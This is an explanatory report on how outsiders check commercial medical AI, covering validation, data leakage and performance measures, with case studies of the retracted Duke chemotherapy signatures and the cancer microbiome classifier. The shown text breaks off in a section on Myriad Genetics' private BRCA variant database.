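# Transparency and reproducibility of commercial AI in genomics and clinical decision support

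## What outsiders need in order to check a medical AI

Medical AI is software that has learned from the records, images or DNA of past patients and makes predictions about new ones. Genomics laboratories use it to process DNA sequences and to assess variants, which are places where a person's DNA differs from a reference sequence. Hospitals use it to estimate risks or suggest diagnoses and treatments. Software that gives clinicians patient-specific information or advice is called clinical decision support.

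Companies sell many medical AI products and often withhold some of what an outsider would need to check them. The material needed includes the patient data, the code that cleaned the data and trained the model, and the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and needs in order to run. A model is proprietary if its owner keeps its formula, code or weights secret or restricts their use. How much of this material an outsider needs depends on the question they want to answer.

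### Reproducibility, replication and external validation

Reproducibility means getting the same result from the same data and code. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report from the main US scientific advisory body, defines it in nearly those words. Checking reproducibility requires the most disclosure, since the checker needs the original patient records as well as the full code. It shows only whether the published procedure produces the published result, which may still not hold for other patients.

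Replication means reaching the same conclusion from new data. It doesn't require access to the original records, but it does require a method described well enough to follow and a comparable dataset, which may not exist. Apple researchers have reported that a model can estimate a person's age to within about three years, on average, from the light signal a smartwatch uses to read the pulse. Neither the model nor the data is public. In *Data-hugging shields proprietary AI models from research that could disprove them*, Karpurapu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried the same task on pulse recordings from about 170,000 people in UK Biobank, a large British research database. Their best neural network was off by 5.24 years on average, compared with 6.98 years for guessing the average age every time. They call this only marginally better than guessing, which is a little harsh given that the error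 is a quarter smaller, but it is still well above the three years Apple researchers reported.

The failed replication does not quite refute Apple's findings, because the data differed. The Biobank recordings were taken from a finger at rest, contained a single pulse each, and covered people roughly between 40 and 70. Apple had wrist recordings collected over as long as three years from adults of all ages. A failed replication leaves open whether such differences explain the result, and access to Apple's model would have resolved much of that uncertainty.

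External validation means testing a finished model on patients from places or periods not represented in the data used to build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, stress that the tester applies the model as its developers specified it, without refitting. The test dataset must include every input the model uses and the actual outcome for each patient. The tester doesn't need the training data or source code, so outsiders can test a model even if they can only access it as sealed software or through the developer's server.

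One good result in one hospital does not finish the job. Patients, treatments and even the definition of an outcome vary between hospitals and change over the years, and for that reason *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that nobody can definitively call a model externally valid. (Usage varies, too. Riley and colleagues call a test on new but similar patients a test of "reproducibility", which in the terms used here is external validation.)

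### The measures of performance

Most of these models give each patient a score. The most common measure of how well the scores work is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with the condition than to a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

To act on a score, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the software flags a patient. Three further measures then apply:

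- Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags.
- Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears.
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition.

Clinicians facing an alert mostly care about the last of these, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is. Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 80%, and 5% of patients are ill. Among 1,000 patients, 50 are ill and the test flags 40 of them. The other 950 are well, and the test wrongly flags 20% of them, or 190. That makes 230 flagged patients, of whom 40 are ill: about 17%. In general, with *p* for the share of patients who are ill,

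positive predictive value = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Keeping the test the same and changing only *p* gives these figures per 1,000 patients:

| Share of patients ill | Ill and flagged | Well but flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 10% | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |

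If a company study recruits equal numbers of ill and healthy people, the developer can truthfully report that 80% of flagged participants were ill. But in a clinic where 5% of patients are ill, only about one in six patients flagged by the same test will have the illness.

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so a model can have a high AUROC and still predict the wrong risks. The agreement between predicted and actual risks is called calibration. Riley and colleagues used data from 38,642 patients to test a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. Its AUROC was 0.81, but when it predicted a risk of death above about 30%, the true risk was 5 to 30 percentage points lower.

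### Why a developer's own figures can run high

A model can memorise quirks of the patients it was trained on. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, showed this using data on 20,207 injured patients. They built models to predict death from four real predictors and ten columns of noise, then scored each model on the same patients it was trained on. With small samples, the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for the full dataset.

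Developers guard against this by testing the model on patients kept out of training, or by more elaborate versions of the same idea. These tests become unreliable when there is data leakage, which occurs when information about the right answers reaches a model in a way that would not happen in real use. Leakage inflates the test score. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) describes a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. In another example, the training and test sets contained tissue images from the same patient, although the claim was about new patients.

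Hospital billing codes are a less obvious case. Staff can revise them throughout a stay and finalise them only after discharge. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* gives the example of a patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain, turns out to have appendicitis, goes into septic shock and dies. A model that "predicts" this death from the complete set of codes is using diagnoses, such as septic shock, that nobody could have known when the patient arrived.

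Leakage can inflate a model's accuracy. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (Hossain, Kibria and Shahriar, 2026) compared four kinds of model with and without the laboratory measurements that doctors use to define kidney disease. Accuracy ranged from 92.5% to 97.5% without those measurements. With them, three of the models reached 100% and the fourth reached 98.75%. The gain looks small only because the starting scores were already high. The perfect scores have no value for early detection, because the models are repeating a diagnosis that the measurements already define.

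Rerunning a model's code can't reveal leakage, because leaky code run on leaky data reproduces the inflated score exactly. Somebody has to read the code and trace where each input came from. Kapoor and Narayanan note that most reviews of published work look only at the papers and so miss errors in the code. External validation often exposes leakage as a drop in performance, but if the new hospital's archive also contains billing codes from after discharge, the score will be inflated there too. Riley and colleagues therefore insist that the inputs in a validation dataset reflect the moment at which clinicians would use the model.

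### What remains uncertain with the code in hand

Outsiders who run a model's published training code may not get the published result. *Challenges of reproducible AI in biomedical data science* (Han, 2025) explains why. Training usually starts from random weights and feeds in the data in random batches, and a common technique called dropout switches off random parts of the network, so two runs can produce different models. Fixing the "seed" that generates the random numbers reduces this variation but does not remove it, because graphics chips calculate in parallel and round slightly differently from run to run. Differences between versions of the underlying software add further variation.

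Data cleaning is a more ordinary reason that results can't be reproduced. Before training, a team decides how to handle missing laboratory values, which outliers to drop and how to rescale the rest. If the paper omits those decisions, another team starting from the same raw records will train on different data. The National Academies relay recommendations to give every version of the data and code a unique identifier and to describe the computing environment in each publication. These remedies help only those who can afford the computing. According to Han, the original AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, took 264 hours to train on specialised chips.

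Most of these problems come from repeating the training, which a checker who has the weights can skip by running the finished model. Chatbot-style language models can still answer the same question differently each time, because they normally generate text with some randomness. Vendors may also update a commercial model after the test. A locked model, whose developers fixed every step and threshold beforehand, gives the clearest test.

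Publishing a model does not make its reasoning understandable. A large neural network has millions of weights or more, and a person can inspect every one without finding a medical reason for a particular prediction. *AI in Drug Discovery* uses the usual term, "black box", for a system whose users can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the steps between them. Secrecy is a separate problem, since a company can also withhold a formula short enough to fit on one page.

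### Testing a model that stays secret

External validation needs only inputs, outputs and outcomes, so a secret model can undergo it. *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* describes two arrangements. The vendor can give the hospital trial access to the software, or the hospital can send its data to the vendor and get the results back. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* used the second arrangement to test products that look for bleeding in the brain on hospital scans. Because the vendor runs the software in this arrangement, the hospital has to trust that the vendor used the same version it sells. Two of the three vendors asked for anonymity, citing commercial confidentiality, so a buyer cannot tell which results belong to which of those two products.

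A stronger design brings the software to the data. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of eight commercial systems that look for diabetic eye disease. The vendors installed their software on a secure server, where it processed about 1.2 million images from 202,886 screening visits in London. No vendor had trained on these images or could see the human graders' decisions. Sensitivity for disease that needs referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and positive predictive value from 17% to 47%. The system with the lowest positive predictive value flagged 73.5% of visits, while the one with the highest flagged 22.8%. The researchers measured these differences, which would matter to a health service choosing a system, without seeing any vendor's code.

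The team needed the vendors' consent, though. It invited 25 companies and gave them 15 months to submit; 8 took part. Rudnicka and colleagues suggest that some of the others may have feared poor results. If so, the published figures make the market as a whole look better than it is. Karpurapu and colleagues want permanent public test platforms for health AI, and point to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has tested vendors' face- and speaker-recognition systems since 1996.

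### Reasons for withholding

Patient privacy is the most serious reason for withholding data, and it constrains researchers who favour openness as much as companies. Rudnicka and colleagues argue for transparent evaluation, but their data-protection rules barred them from sharing individual patients' records, so they offer a fully anonymised dataset on request. Genomic data are even harder to anonymise, because a DNA sequence identifies the person it came from and partly describes their relatives.

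Licences can also prevent developers from sharing data, since a company that trains a model on somebody else's database usually has no right to pass the records on. UK Biobank, for instance, makes researchers apply for access and work on its own cloud platform, and does not let them download individual participants' data. Karpurapu and colleagues put the access fee at £3,000 for three years, plus computing charges.

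Companies also have a commercial reason to withhold a model's weights, which are expensive to produce and cheap to copy. A rival who obtained them could sell much the same product. *YOLO11m-Based Artificial Intelligence Versus Orthopaedic Physician Panels for Arthroscopy-Referenced Three-Category MRI Classification*, which describes a model that grades shoulder-tendon injuries on scans, withholds the weights and code as "commercially sensitive intellectual property" and acknowledges that outsiders therefore cannot reproduce all 258 of the model's classifications. Releasing code also creates work, since outsiders ask for documentation, fixes and help that a small firm may not have the staff to provide. Companies may also worry that someone could run a freely available model on kinds of patients for whom it was never meant, with no one monitoring the results.

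Critics answer that secrecy harms patients. Collins and colleagues call withholding a model a clear barrier to independent evaluation, which may leave only the developers' own favourable findings in print. Karpurapu and colleagues add that US health-privacy law, meant to protect patients, now helps vendors of record systems keep large datasets to themselves and so shields their algorithms from scrutiny. The two sides would disagree much less if they matched each reason for secrecy to what it protects. Privacy is a reason to withhold records, but rarely code. Trade secrecy is a reason to withhold code and weights, but it gives a company little reason to refuse a test like the London one, in which the software's inner workings stayed secret and the patients' data stayed inside the health service.

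### Routes to patients in the United States

Medical AI reaches American patients by four main routes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes some products as medical devices. Others are laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs and runs. Some decision-support software is exempt from device rules. Finally, some prediction tools are built into the federally certified software that hospitals and clinics use to keep patient records.

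## Two genomic cancer predictors that outsiders took apart

Two methods that used genetic data to make predictions about cancer drew wide attention and had begun to move towards clinical use before outsiders showed that their results came from data-handling errors. Researchers at Duke University built the first, a way of choosing chemotherapy, and used it to assign patients to drugs in clinical trials. The second was meant to recognise cancers from traces of microbial DNA, and it led to a start-up called Micronoma. In both cases the outsiders worked mostly from public data, but the Duke group had documented its method so poorly that they had to infer what it had done before they could check the results.

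### Choosing chemotherapy from cell lines

Doctors often cannot tell in advance which patients a chemotherapy drug will help. In ovarian cancer, for instance, about 70% of patients respond to the standard first treatment. The Duke researchers hoped to use cancer cells grown in the laboratory to learn how sensitive tumours differ from resistant ones. The US National Cancer Institute tests drugs on a panel of about 60 such cell lines, known as the NCI60, and publishes how much each drug slows the growth of each line. Other public data, measured with chips called microarrays, show how active thousands of genes are in each line.

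Potti, Dressman and colleagues (2006), in *Genomic signatures to guide the use of chemotherapeutics*, combined the two kinds of data. For each drug, the method had three steps:

1. Pick the cell lines that are most sensitive to the drug and those that are most resistant.
2. Find the genes whose activity differs most between the two groups. These genes are the drug's "signature".
3. Fit a model to those genes, then give it a patient's tumour profile and let it predict whether the drug will work.

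The paper reported success with seven drugs and some early success with combinations. Growth data on the cell lines exist for every chemotherapy drug in use, so the method seemed likely to work very widely. Three of the paper's authors applied for a patent on the method. Later papers extended it to more drugs, and Bonnefoi and colleagues (2007) suggested that choosing treatment this way might have raised the response rate among certain breast cancer patients from 44% to 70%. By 2009, a trial called TOP0602 was using signatures to decide which lung cancer patients got cisplatin and which got pemetrexed.

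### Rebuilding an undocumented analysis

Cancer researchers at the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston wanted to use the method too, so the centre's statisticians tried to reproduce it. Coombes, Wang and Baggerly (2007) used the published data and extra details from the Duke authors. They found several simple errors, concluded that the method did not work, and posted code that reproduces their whole analysis. Two of the Duke authors, Anil Potti and Joseph Nevins, replied that their approach was "reproducible and robust".

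Two of the statisticians, Baggerly and Coombes, kept investigating. In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (2009), they used the raw data and the reported results to infer what the Duke group must have done in between, a method they call "forensic bioinformatics."

The first clue was that the Duke group's counts of sensitive and resistant patients were nearly the reverse of those in the public datasets it cited. The group had tested its signature for the drug doxorubicin on 122 leukaemia patients, describing 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant. The datasets also covered 122 patients, but with 94 sensitive and 28 resistant, as if somebody had swapped the labels.

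The Duke group then posted the data behind this test in a table without row or column names. Baggerly and Coombes worked out by experiment how the group had rescaled the numbers, rescaled the public NCI60 data the same way, and compared every row of one table with every row of the other. All 8,958 rows matched perfectly, which let them identify the 22 cell lines used to build the signature. One of the lines labelled "sensitive" was NCI/ADR-RES, which is short for "adriamycin resistant", and adriamycin is another name for doxorubicin. So the training labels were backwards as well, and a model trained on reversed labels recommends the drug to the patients it is least likely to help.

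Only 84 of the 122 patient samples in the test data were distinct, and one appeared four times, labeled sensitive once and resistant three times. After Baggerly and Coombes contacted the journal, the Duke group published a correction and replaced the table with a list of 95 samples. Only 80 were distinct, and six of those were still labeled both sensitive and resistant.

Baggerly and Coombes tried to recreate the cisplatin signature. The 45 entries on the published gene list did not separate sensitive from resistant cell lines. When Baggerly and Coombes moved every entry down one row in the data table, the two groups separated clearly. Somebody had misaligned the gene names with the measurements, so the published list named the gene next to each one the software had picked.

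They still had to identify the cell lines the Duke group had used. They started from a plausible guess, ran the group's own software, and counted how many genes in the output matched the shifted list. Then they changed the status of one cell line at a time, keeping whichever change raised the count most. The count rose from 30 to 41 and stopped there. The resulting picture of gene activity was identical to the published one.

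The four entries that never matched included ERCC1 and ERCC4, two DNA-repair genes that the cisplatin paper had singled out as a sign that the signature made biological sense. The software had not selected either gene. Two of the four entries were not on the microarray used, so nobody had measured them. For pemetrexed, the other drug in the TOP0602 trial, all 85 entries matched after the one-row shift, but the sensitive and resistant labels were reversed.

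The rules for drug combinations were no better. For a treatment with four drugs, Baggerly and Coombes found this formula embedded in a spreadsheet, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are the predicted chances that a patient is sensitive to each drug:

combined chance = *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* − *abcd*.

If each of the four drugs independently has a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The formula gives 2 − 0.0625, or about 194%. Every value it produced for the real patients was above 100%, and the Duke group had rescaled the results to fit between 0 and 1. Two other combinations used two other rules, so it was unclear which rule the breast cancer study had validated. In that study the best single predictor, for cyclophosphamide, had a reported AUROC of 0.943. Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction scored 0.348, which is worse than guessing. The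 body has to convert cyclophosphamide into its active form, so the drug does nothing to cells in a dish, and the cell lines could not have shown who was sensitive to it.

These mistakes were simple and in principle fixable, so the statisticians also tried the method without them. Coombes, Wang and Baggerly report in *Genomic signatures based on the NCI60 cell lines* that signatures built from the most sensitive and most resistant cell lines did no better than chance on patient data. This result is more damaging than the mistakes themselves, because correcting them did not make the method work.

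### Retractions and the Institute of Medicine's report

Baggerly and Coombes warned that the trial could harm patients, because if the method worked, the reversed pemetrexed labels would lead doctors to give people the wrong drug. If the method didn't work, doctors would learn little from the trial. In late 2009, Duke suspended its three trials that relied on the signatures. It restarted them in early 2010 after an outside review and closed them for good later that year.

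The *Journal of Clinical Oncology* issued the first retraction in mid-November 2010, after Nevins found that he could not reproduce the paper's method, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Journal retracts paper based on withdrawn work* (2011). Potti resigned that month. *Nature Medicine* retracted the original paper in January 2011, and the Duke Chronicle's *Withdrawal of 2006 paper marks second retraction* (2011) quotes the authors as "unable to reproduce certain crucial experiments". The *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a lung cancer paper in March. Almost a year later, the *Journal of the American Medical Association* retracted a breast cancer paper that relied on the same method, as Oransky (2012) reported.

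In 2015 the US Office of Research Integrity found that Potti had committed research misconduct by including false data in his work. He neither admitted nor denied the finding. Baggerly and Coombes had not alleged misconduct. With their method, they could show that a label was wrong but could not determine how that had happened.

The National Cancer Institute asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, what should change. The institute's report, *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012), concerns tests that run many molecular measurements through a computer model. It recommended that developers of such a test:

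- make the data behind it available in an independently managed database, together with the code and the full computational procedure;
- lock the model before confirming it on samples that played no part in building it;
- keep the locked version unchanged while a trial uses it to direct treatment.

The Duke signatures show why locking matters. Baggerly and Coombes compared 12 versions of the cell-line information that the Duke group and its collaborators had released between 2006 and 2009. For every drug that appeared more than once, the sensitive and resistant labels had flipped at least once. A locked model has one set of labels that others can check. However, the recommendations did not bind companies or journals.

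### Microbial DNA as a sign of cancer

Eight years later, a second, much better documented predictor appeared. Sequencing machines read whatever DNA is in a sample, in short fragments called reads. Reads from a tumour sample can therefore include DNA from bacteria and viruses, some of which cause cancer. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for microbial reads in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large US archive of sequences from tumours, healthy tissue and blood. They trained models on 17,625 samples and reported a distinctive microbial signature in 32 of 33 cancer types. Most of the models were 95% to 100% accurate. The team also distinguished samples from 69 healthy people and 100 cancer patients using only microbial material in blood plasma, which raised the prospect of a blood test.

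Micronoma set out to sell a genomic cancer predictor. TechNewsLit (2020) reported in August that the company was licensing its scientific founders' discoveries and raising $3 million. Micronoma later announced that its lung cancer test, OncobiotaLUNG, had received the FDA's breakthrough device designation. The designation speeds up the agency's review of a promising product but is not an approval.

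Poore and colleagues had published their code, the microbial counts for each sample before and after processing, and a website listing the microbes on which each model relied most. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, noticed from the website that the models relied on microbes that were implausible in a human body. The top microbe for prostate cancer lives in hydrothermal vents on the sea floor, and the one for cervical cancer is a virus that infects grapevines. Implausible microbes do not prove that a model is wrong, but they gave the critics a reason to examine the underlying counts.

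### Human DNA counted as bacterial

Poore and colleagues started from the reads that the archive's software had failed to match to the human genome. That matching is imperfect, so many of the unmatched reads are human. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, downloaded the original data for three cancers and compared the unmatched reads with a newer, complete human genome. On average, each sample still contained between 1.4 million and 3.3 million human reads.

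Those reads then went into Kraken, a program that assigns each read to the organism whose genome it matches. The database for this step held almost 60,000 microbial genomes and no human genome. Many of the bacterial genomes were unfinished drafts, which sometimes contain stray pieces of human DNA mislabeled as bacterial. Kraken counted any human read that matched one of those pieces as bacterial.

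Gihawi and colleagues traced this through a single bladder tumour, in which the 2020 study had reported 327,985 *Streptococcus* reads. They found one such read when they used a database of finished bacterial genomes plus the human genome. To see where the others came from, they built a database of all the *Streptococcus* genomes public in 2016, including drafts. It produced more than 1.4 million matches, and 98.1% of the matching reads were human. Adding the human genome to the same database cut the matches to 10,792.

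The problem affected the whole dataset. The reanalysis found that, among counts of ten or more, 98.5% of those for bladder cancer were at least ten times too high, as were 97.9% for breast cancer and 92.9% for head and neck cancer.

### A normalization step that leaked the answer

Inflated counts alone would not explain why the models were nearly perfect. Gihawi and colleagues point to normalization, which adjusts data from different laboratories to make them comparable. Poore and colleagues needed such a step because the archive's samples came from several sequencing centres with different equipment. This was a problem because the centres had handled different cancers. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the samples for ten cancer types came only from the University of North Carolina.

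In an invented example of how this can go wrong, two laboratories, North and South, sequence ten tumours and look for a virus that none of the patients has. North handles all four adrenal tumours and one lung tumour, and South handles the other five lung tumours. The software replaces each zero with 0.5 because it cannot take the logarithm of zero. It then doubles all of North's values because North tends to detect half as many microbes overall as South.

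| Laboratory | Tumours | Raw count | Zero replaced | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4 adrenal | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| North | 1 lung | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| South | 5 lung | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A model looking for adrenal cancer can now use the rule "above 0.75 means adrenal". It finds all four adrenal tumours and correctly excludes five of the six lung tumours, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83%, even though none of the samples contained the virus. The software did not have the tumour types, but the values it produced depended on which laboratory had handled each sample, and the laboratory was linked to tumour type. In a hospital that sends every sample to one laboratory, all the patients would get the same value and the rule would be useless.

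This is a kind of data leakage that is hard to notice. Setting aside some of the ten patients for testing would not reveal it, because the normalization has already altered their data too.

Something similar happened with *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects crustaceans. All 79 adrenal cancer samples had a raw count of zero. After normalization, 71 of them had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 of the thousands of other samples had a value that low. A single cut-off therefore identifies 90% of the adrenal cancers. About half of the samples it flags are adrenal cancers, although they make up less than half a percent of the dataset.

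Gihawi and colleagues then ran a more general test. They selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the table contained no information. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalized values and ran the original team's code on the table's 12,803 tumours. The models reached a median sensitivity of 94% and a median specificity of 90%. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, they did at least as well as the published models.

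The critics could not tell exactly where the normalization had gone wrong, but they had its input and output values, which were enough to show that there was an error.

### The authors' reply and the retraction

The original team defended its conclusions at length. Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, made four main points:

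- The normalization software never received the cancer type. Within a single sequencing centre, models did equally well on raw and normalized data.
- Only about 1% of the genomes in the database contained any human sequence, and removing every affected group of microbes hardly changed the models' performance.
- Much of the drop in microbial reads came from a human genome sequence that did not exist when the team did its work.
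- The critics never checked whether their own cleaned-up counts differed between cancers. When the original team did so, it found that they did.

The first half of the first point does not answer the objection, because the software can learn the cancer type from the laboratory, as in the example above. The comparison within single centres is a better argument. But Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025) found in *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer* that even within a centre, a label recording where each tissue sample came from predicted the cancer type with a median AUROC of 0.92, so a model could be recognising the source of the sample.

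The 1% figure sounds more reassuring than it is. Ge, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, explain that the stray human pieces are usually sequences that the human genome repeats many times over, so one contaminated bacterial genome can attract tens of thousands of human reads. The third point is fair as a defence of the team's diligence, though it has no bearing on whether the counts were right. (The team could also have put the older human genome in its database in 2020.)

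*Nature* retracted the paper on June 26, 2024. According to the notice, reprinted in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024), expert reviewers had considered both the criticism and the reply, and some of the conclusions "are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction. Rob Knight, who led the research, called it warranted but stood by the paper's major conclusions, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

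By then, more than a dozen other studies had used the same data. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin retracted one of them, on predicting survival and drug response, after an updated analysis did not reproduce the original results (*Retraction Note*). None of the reanalyses tested Micronoma's product.

### Research on the cancer microbiome since the retraction

Later studies have found real microbes in some tumours, but far fewer than the 2020 paper reported. Ge and colleagues examined all 5,734 whole-genome samples then in the archive, covering 25 cancer types. Half of the earlier counts they compared were at least 56 times too high. They found no evidence of a microbial community in any of the cancers, but they found single microbes where doctors would expect them. For example, 50 of 64 cervical tumours had more than 1,000 reads from human papillomavirus. They also point out that the archive's RNA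 data, which the 2020 study included, come from a laboratory method that captures almost no bacterial RNA, so any bacteria found there are almost certainly contamination.

The 2025 study by Gihawi and colleagues is closer to a replication, because it used 8,908 new patients with 22 types of cancer, from a British sequencing project whose samples vary much less between laboratories. Only colorectal tumours had microbes distinctive enough to identify them reliably, with a positive predictive value of 95%. Across all the cancer types, the median AUROC was fairly high at 0.85, but the median positive predictive value was 18%, so for a typical cancer most of the flagged tumours were another type.

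Austin and Korem defended the general idea that zero counts, once normalized, can legitimately differ between diseases. One reason is that the normalized value can depend on everything else in the sample, so it may carry real information about other microbes. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, objects that they misstate the criticism, which rested on two separate errors. Their point somewhat weakens the all-zero test on its own, but it does not vindicate the 2020 paper, because the other counts in its samples were largely miscounted human DNA.

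Zhu and colleagues, writing in October 2026, still think tumour sequencing can detect microbes reliably if researchers remove human reads thoroughly, use clean databases and choose a normalization method suited to data with many zeros.

### How long the checks took

| | Duke signatures | Tumour microbiome classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Public | Public |
| Processed data | Partly public, without names on rows or columns | Public, before and after normalization |
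| Code | Model-fitting software, but no script for the full analysis | Public |
| Main gaps | Cell lines used, correct gene lists, combination rules | The microbial genome database |
| Publication to first published criticism | About 1 year | About 3 years |
| First criticism to retraction of the main paper | Just over 3 years | Under 18 months |

Both papers were retracted a little over four years after publication, so openness did not get the second one retracted any sooner. Statisticians at M.D. Anderson began checking the Duke method early because colleagues wanted to use it at once, and then spent years reconstructing what they could have read in a script. Few people seem to have examined the microbial counts closely before 2023, but Steven Salzberg, the senior author of the main reanalysis, told Retraction Watch that after downloading the data his group saw the huge mistakes "almost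 right away".

Expertise mattered as well as access. Salzberg's laboratory had helped develop Kraken and had already published on human DNA in bacterial genomes. Baggerly and Coombes recognised the one-row shift in the cisplatin list because they had seen the same error in the group's earlier work.

The most useful file in the second case was probably the table of raw counts. If Poore and colleagues had released only the normalized data used to train their models, nobody could have seen that the values behind the predictions had originally been zeros. The only large item they did not post was their genome database, which was too big to put online at more than 1.3 terabytes, but they described how they had built it. Gihawi and colleagues therefore had to demonstrate the contamination with their own databases, and Sepich-Poore and colleagues could object that the critics had never examined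 the original.

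## Myriad Genetics: a private variant database and a secret drug-matching formula

Myriad Genetics, a testing company in Salt Lake City, sells two kinds of test that outsiders cannot fully check. Its tests for inherited cancer risk draw on a database of past patients that the company has kept largely private since 2004. Clinicians and rival laboratories responded by building public databases. Myriad's other test, GeneSight, sorts psychiatric drugs according to a patient's genes, using a formula that the company does not publish. The statisticians who discredited the Duke chemotherapy signatures could start from public data, but nobody outside Myriad has equivalent data for its tests. The main evidence for GeneSight comes from clinical trials, which can show whether patients do better but not whether the formula is sound.

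### How a laboratory classifies a variant

Cells use the genes BRCA1 and BRCA2 to repair DNA. A woman who inherits a variant that disables either gene has a lifetime risk of 40% to 80% for breast cancer and 11% to 40% for ovarian cancer, according to *Consistency of BRCA1 and BRCA2 Variant Classifications Among Clinical Diagnostic Laboratories*. About one in 250 people of European descent has such a variant. Geneticists call these variants pathogenic, or disease-causing. But testing has found tens of thousands of variants in the two genes, and most are harmless.

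A laboratory that finds a variant has to decide which kind it is. Most commercial laboratories follow guidelines from two American professional bodies, which define five classes: benign, likely benign, uncertain significance, likely pathogenic and pathogenic. The staff weigh several kinds of evidence:

- how common the variant is in the general population, since a common variant is unlikely to carry a high risk of cancer;
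- whether the relatives who have the variant are the ones who developed cancer;
- whether the variant damages the protein or disrupts the way the cell reads the gene, which laboratory experiments or prediction software can suggest;
- what illnesses other people with the same variant have had.

If the evidence is limited or contradictory, the laboratory reports a variant of uncertain significance, which the doctor cannot act on. A wrong classification is worse. Professional guidelines recommend that breast cancer patients with a pathogenic BRCA variant consider having both breasts removed, so a false positive can lead to needless surgery.

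### Why the number of past patients matters

Many variants are so rare that a laboratory sees each one only a few times. *Sorry you asked?*, a history of the legal fight over gene patents, notes that not even a national health system has enough examples to interpret the rare ones on its own. Myriad came closest to having enough because it received almost every American sample until 2013, when its patent monopoly on commercial BRCA testing ended.

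The company built a tool called Pheno to exploit this. *Myriad’s Multidisciplinary Approach and Consistent Investment in Variant Classification*, a 2025 company white paper by Mundt, McGreevy and colleagues, describes how it works. Pheno compares the personal and family cancer histories of everyone in the database who has a given variant with those of people who have a known pathogenic variant and people who have none. Each new patient with the variant adds to the evidence. When the result reaches statistical significance, the software alerts a committee, which reviews the case before changing any classification.

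An invented example shows how much the number of patients matters. Suppose 60% of people with pathogenic variants have a close relative with breast cancer, compared with 30% of other people. Each carrier of a new variant who has such a relative doubles the odds that the variant is pathogenic (0.6 / 0.3). Each carrier without one multiplies the odds by 0.4 / 0.7, or about 0.57. If a laboratory has seen ten unrelated carriers, six of them with an affected relative, the odds change by a factor of

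2⁶ × 0.571⁴ ≈ 7.

Starting from even odds, that makes the variant about 87% likely to be pathogenic, which is too uncertain to justify surgery. A laboratory that has seen 50 carriers in the same proportions gets a factor of about 15,000 and can be confident that the variant is pathogenic.

Myriad reports that Pheno's positive and negative predictive values are above 99.5%, and that 60% of the company's reclassifications rely on Pheno and other in-house tools. Mundt and colleagues add that variants with a Pheno result often have no other evidence for classifying them. They mean this as praise for the tool, but it also means that those variants are classified using only patient histories that nobody outside the company can examine.

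This advantage lets Myriad report fewer uncertain results. Around the time its monopoly ended, the company claimed that 3% of its BRCA analyses gave an uncertain result, compared with about 20% at most European laboratories, according to *Our Shared Code*. By 2023 its rates were 0.3% for BRCA1 and 0.7% for BRCA2. These figures are impressive if the classifications are right, but a laboratory could also lower its rate by being less cautious. Myriad tested 1.45 million people between 2006 and 2016 and amended 59,955 reports as classifications changed, according to The Cancer Letter's *Myriad’s Variant Reclassification Study published in JAMA*.

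### What Myriad closed and what the Supreme Court opened

Myriad contributed to a public database until 2004, then stopped sharing most of its data. Clinicians who used its online system had to click through an agreement not to share data without permission. Company scientists and executives argued that the public databases were poorly curated and that contributing to them would do more harm than good. *Choosing a BRCA Genetic Testing Laboratory* reports this defence but also cites an account in which Myriad gave a commercial motive. Mark Capone, the company's president at the time, made clear that Myriad would use its database to fend off cheaper competitors once it lost its patents, according to Citeline's *Myriad Wields Proprietary Database To Protect Testing Market*.

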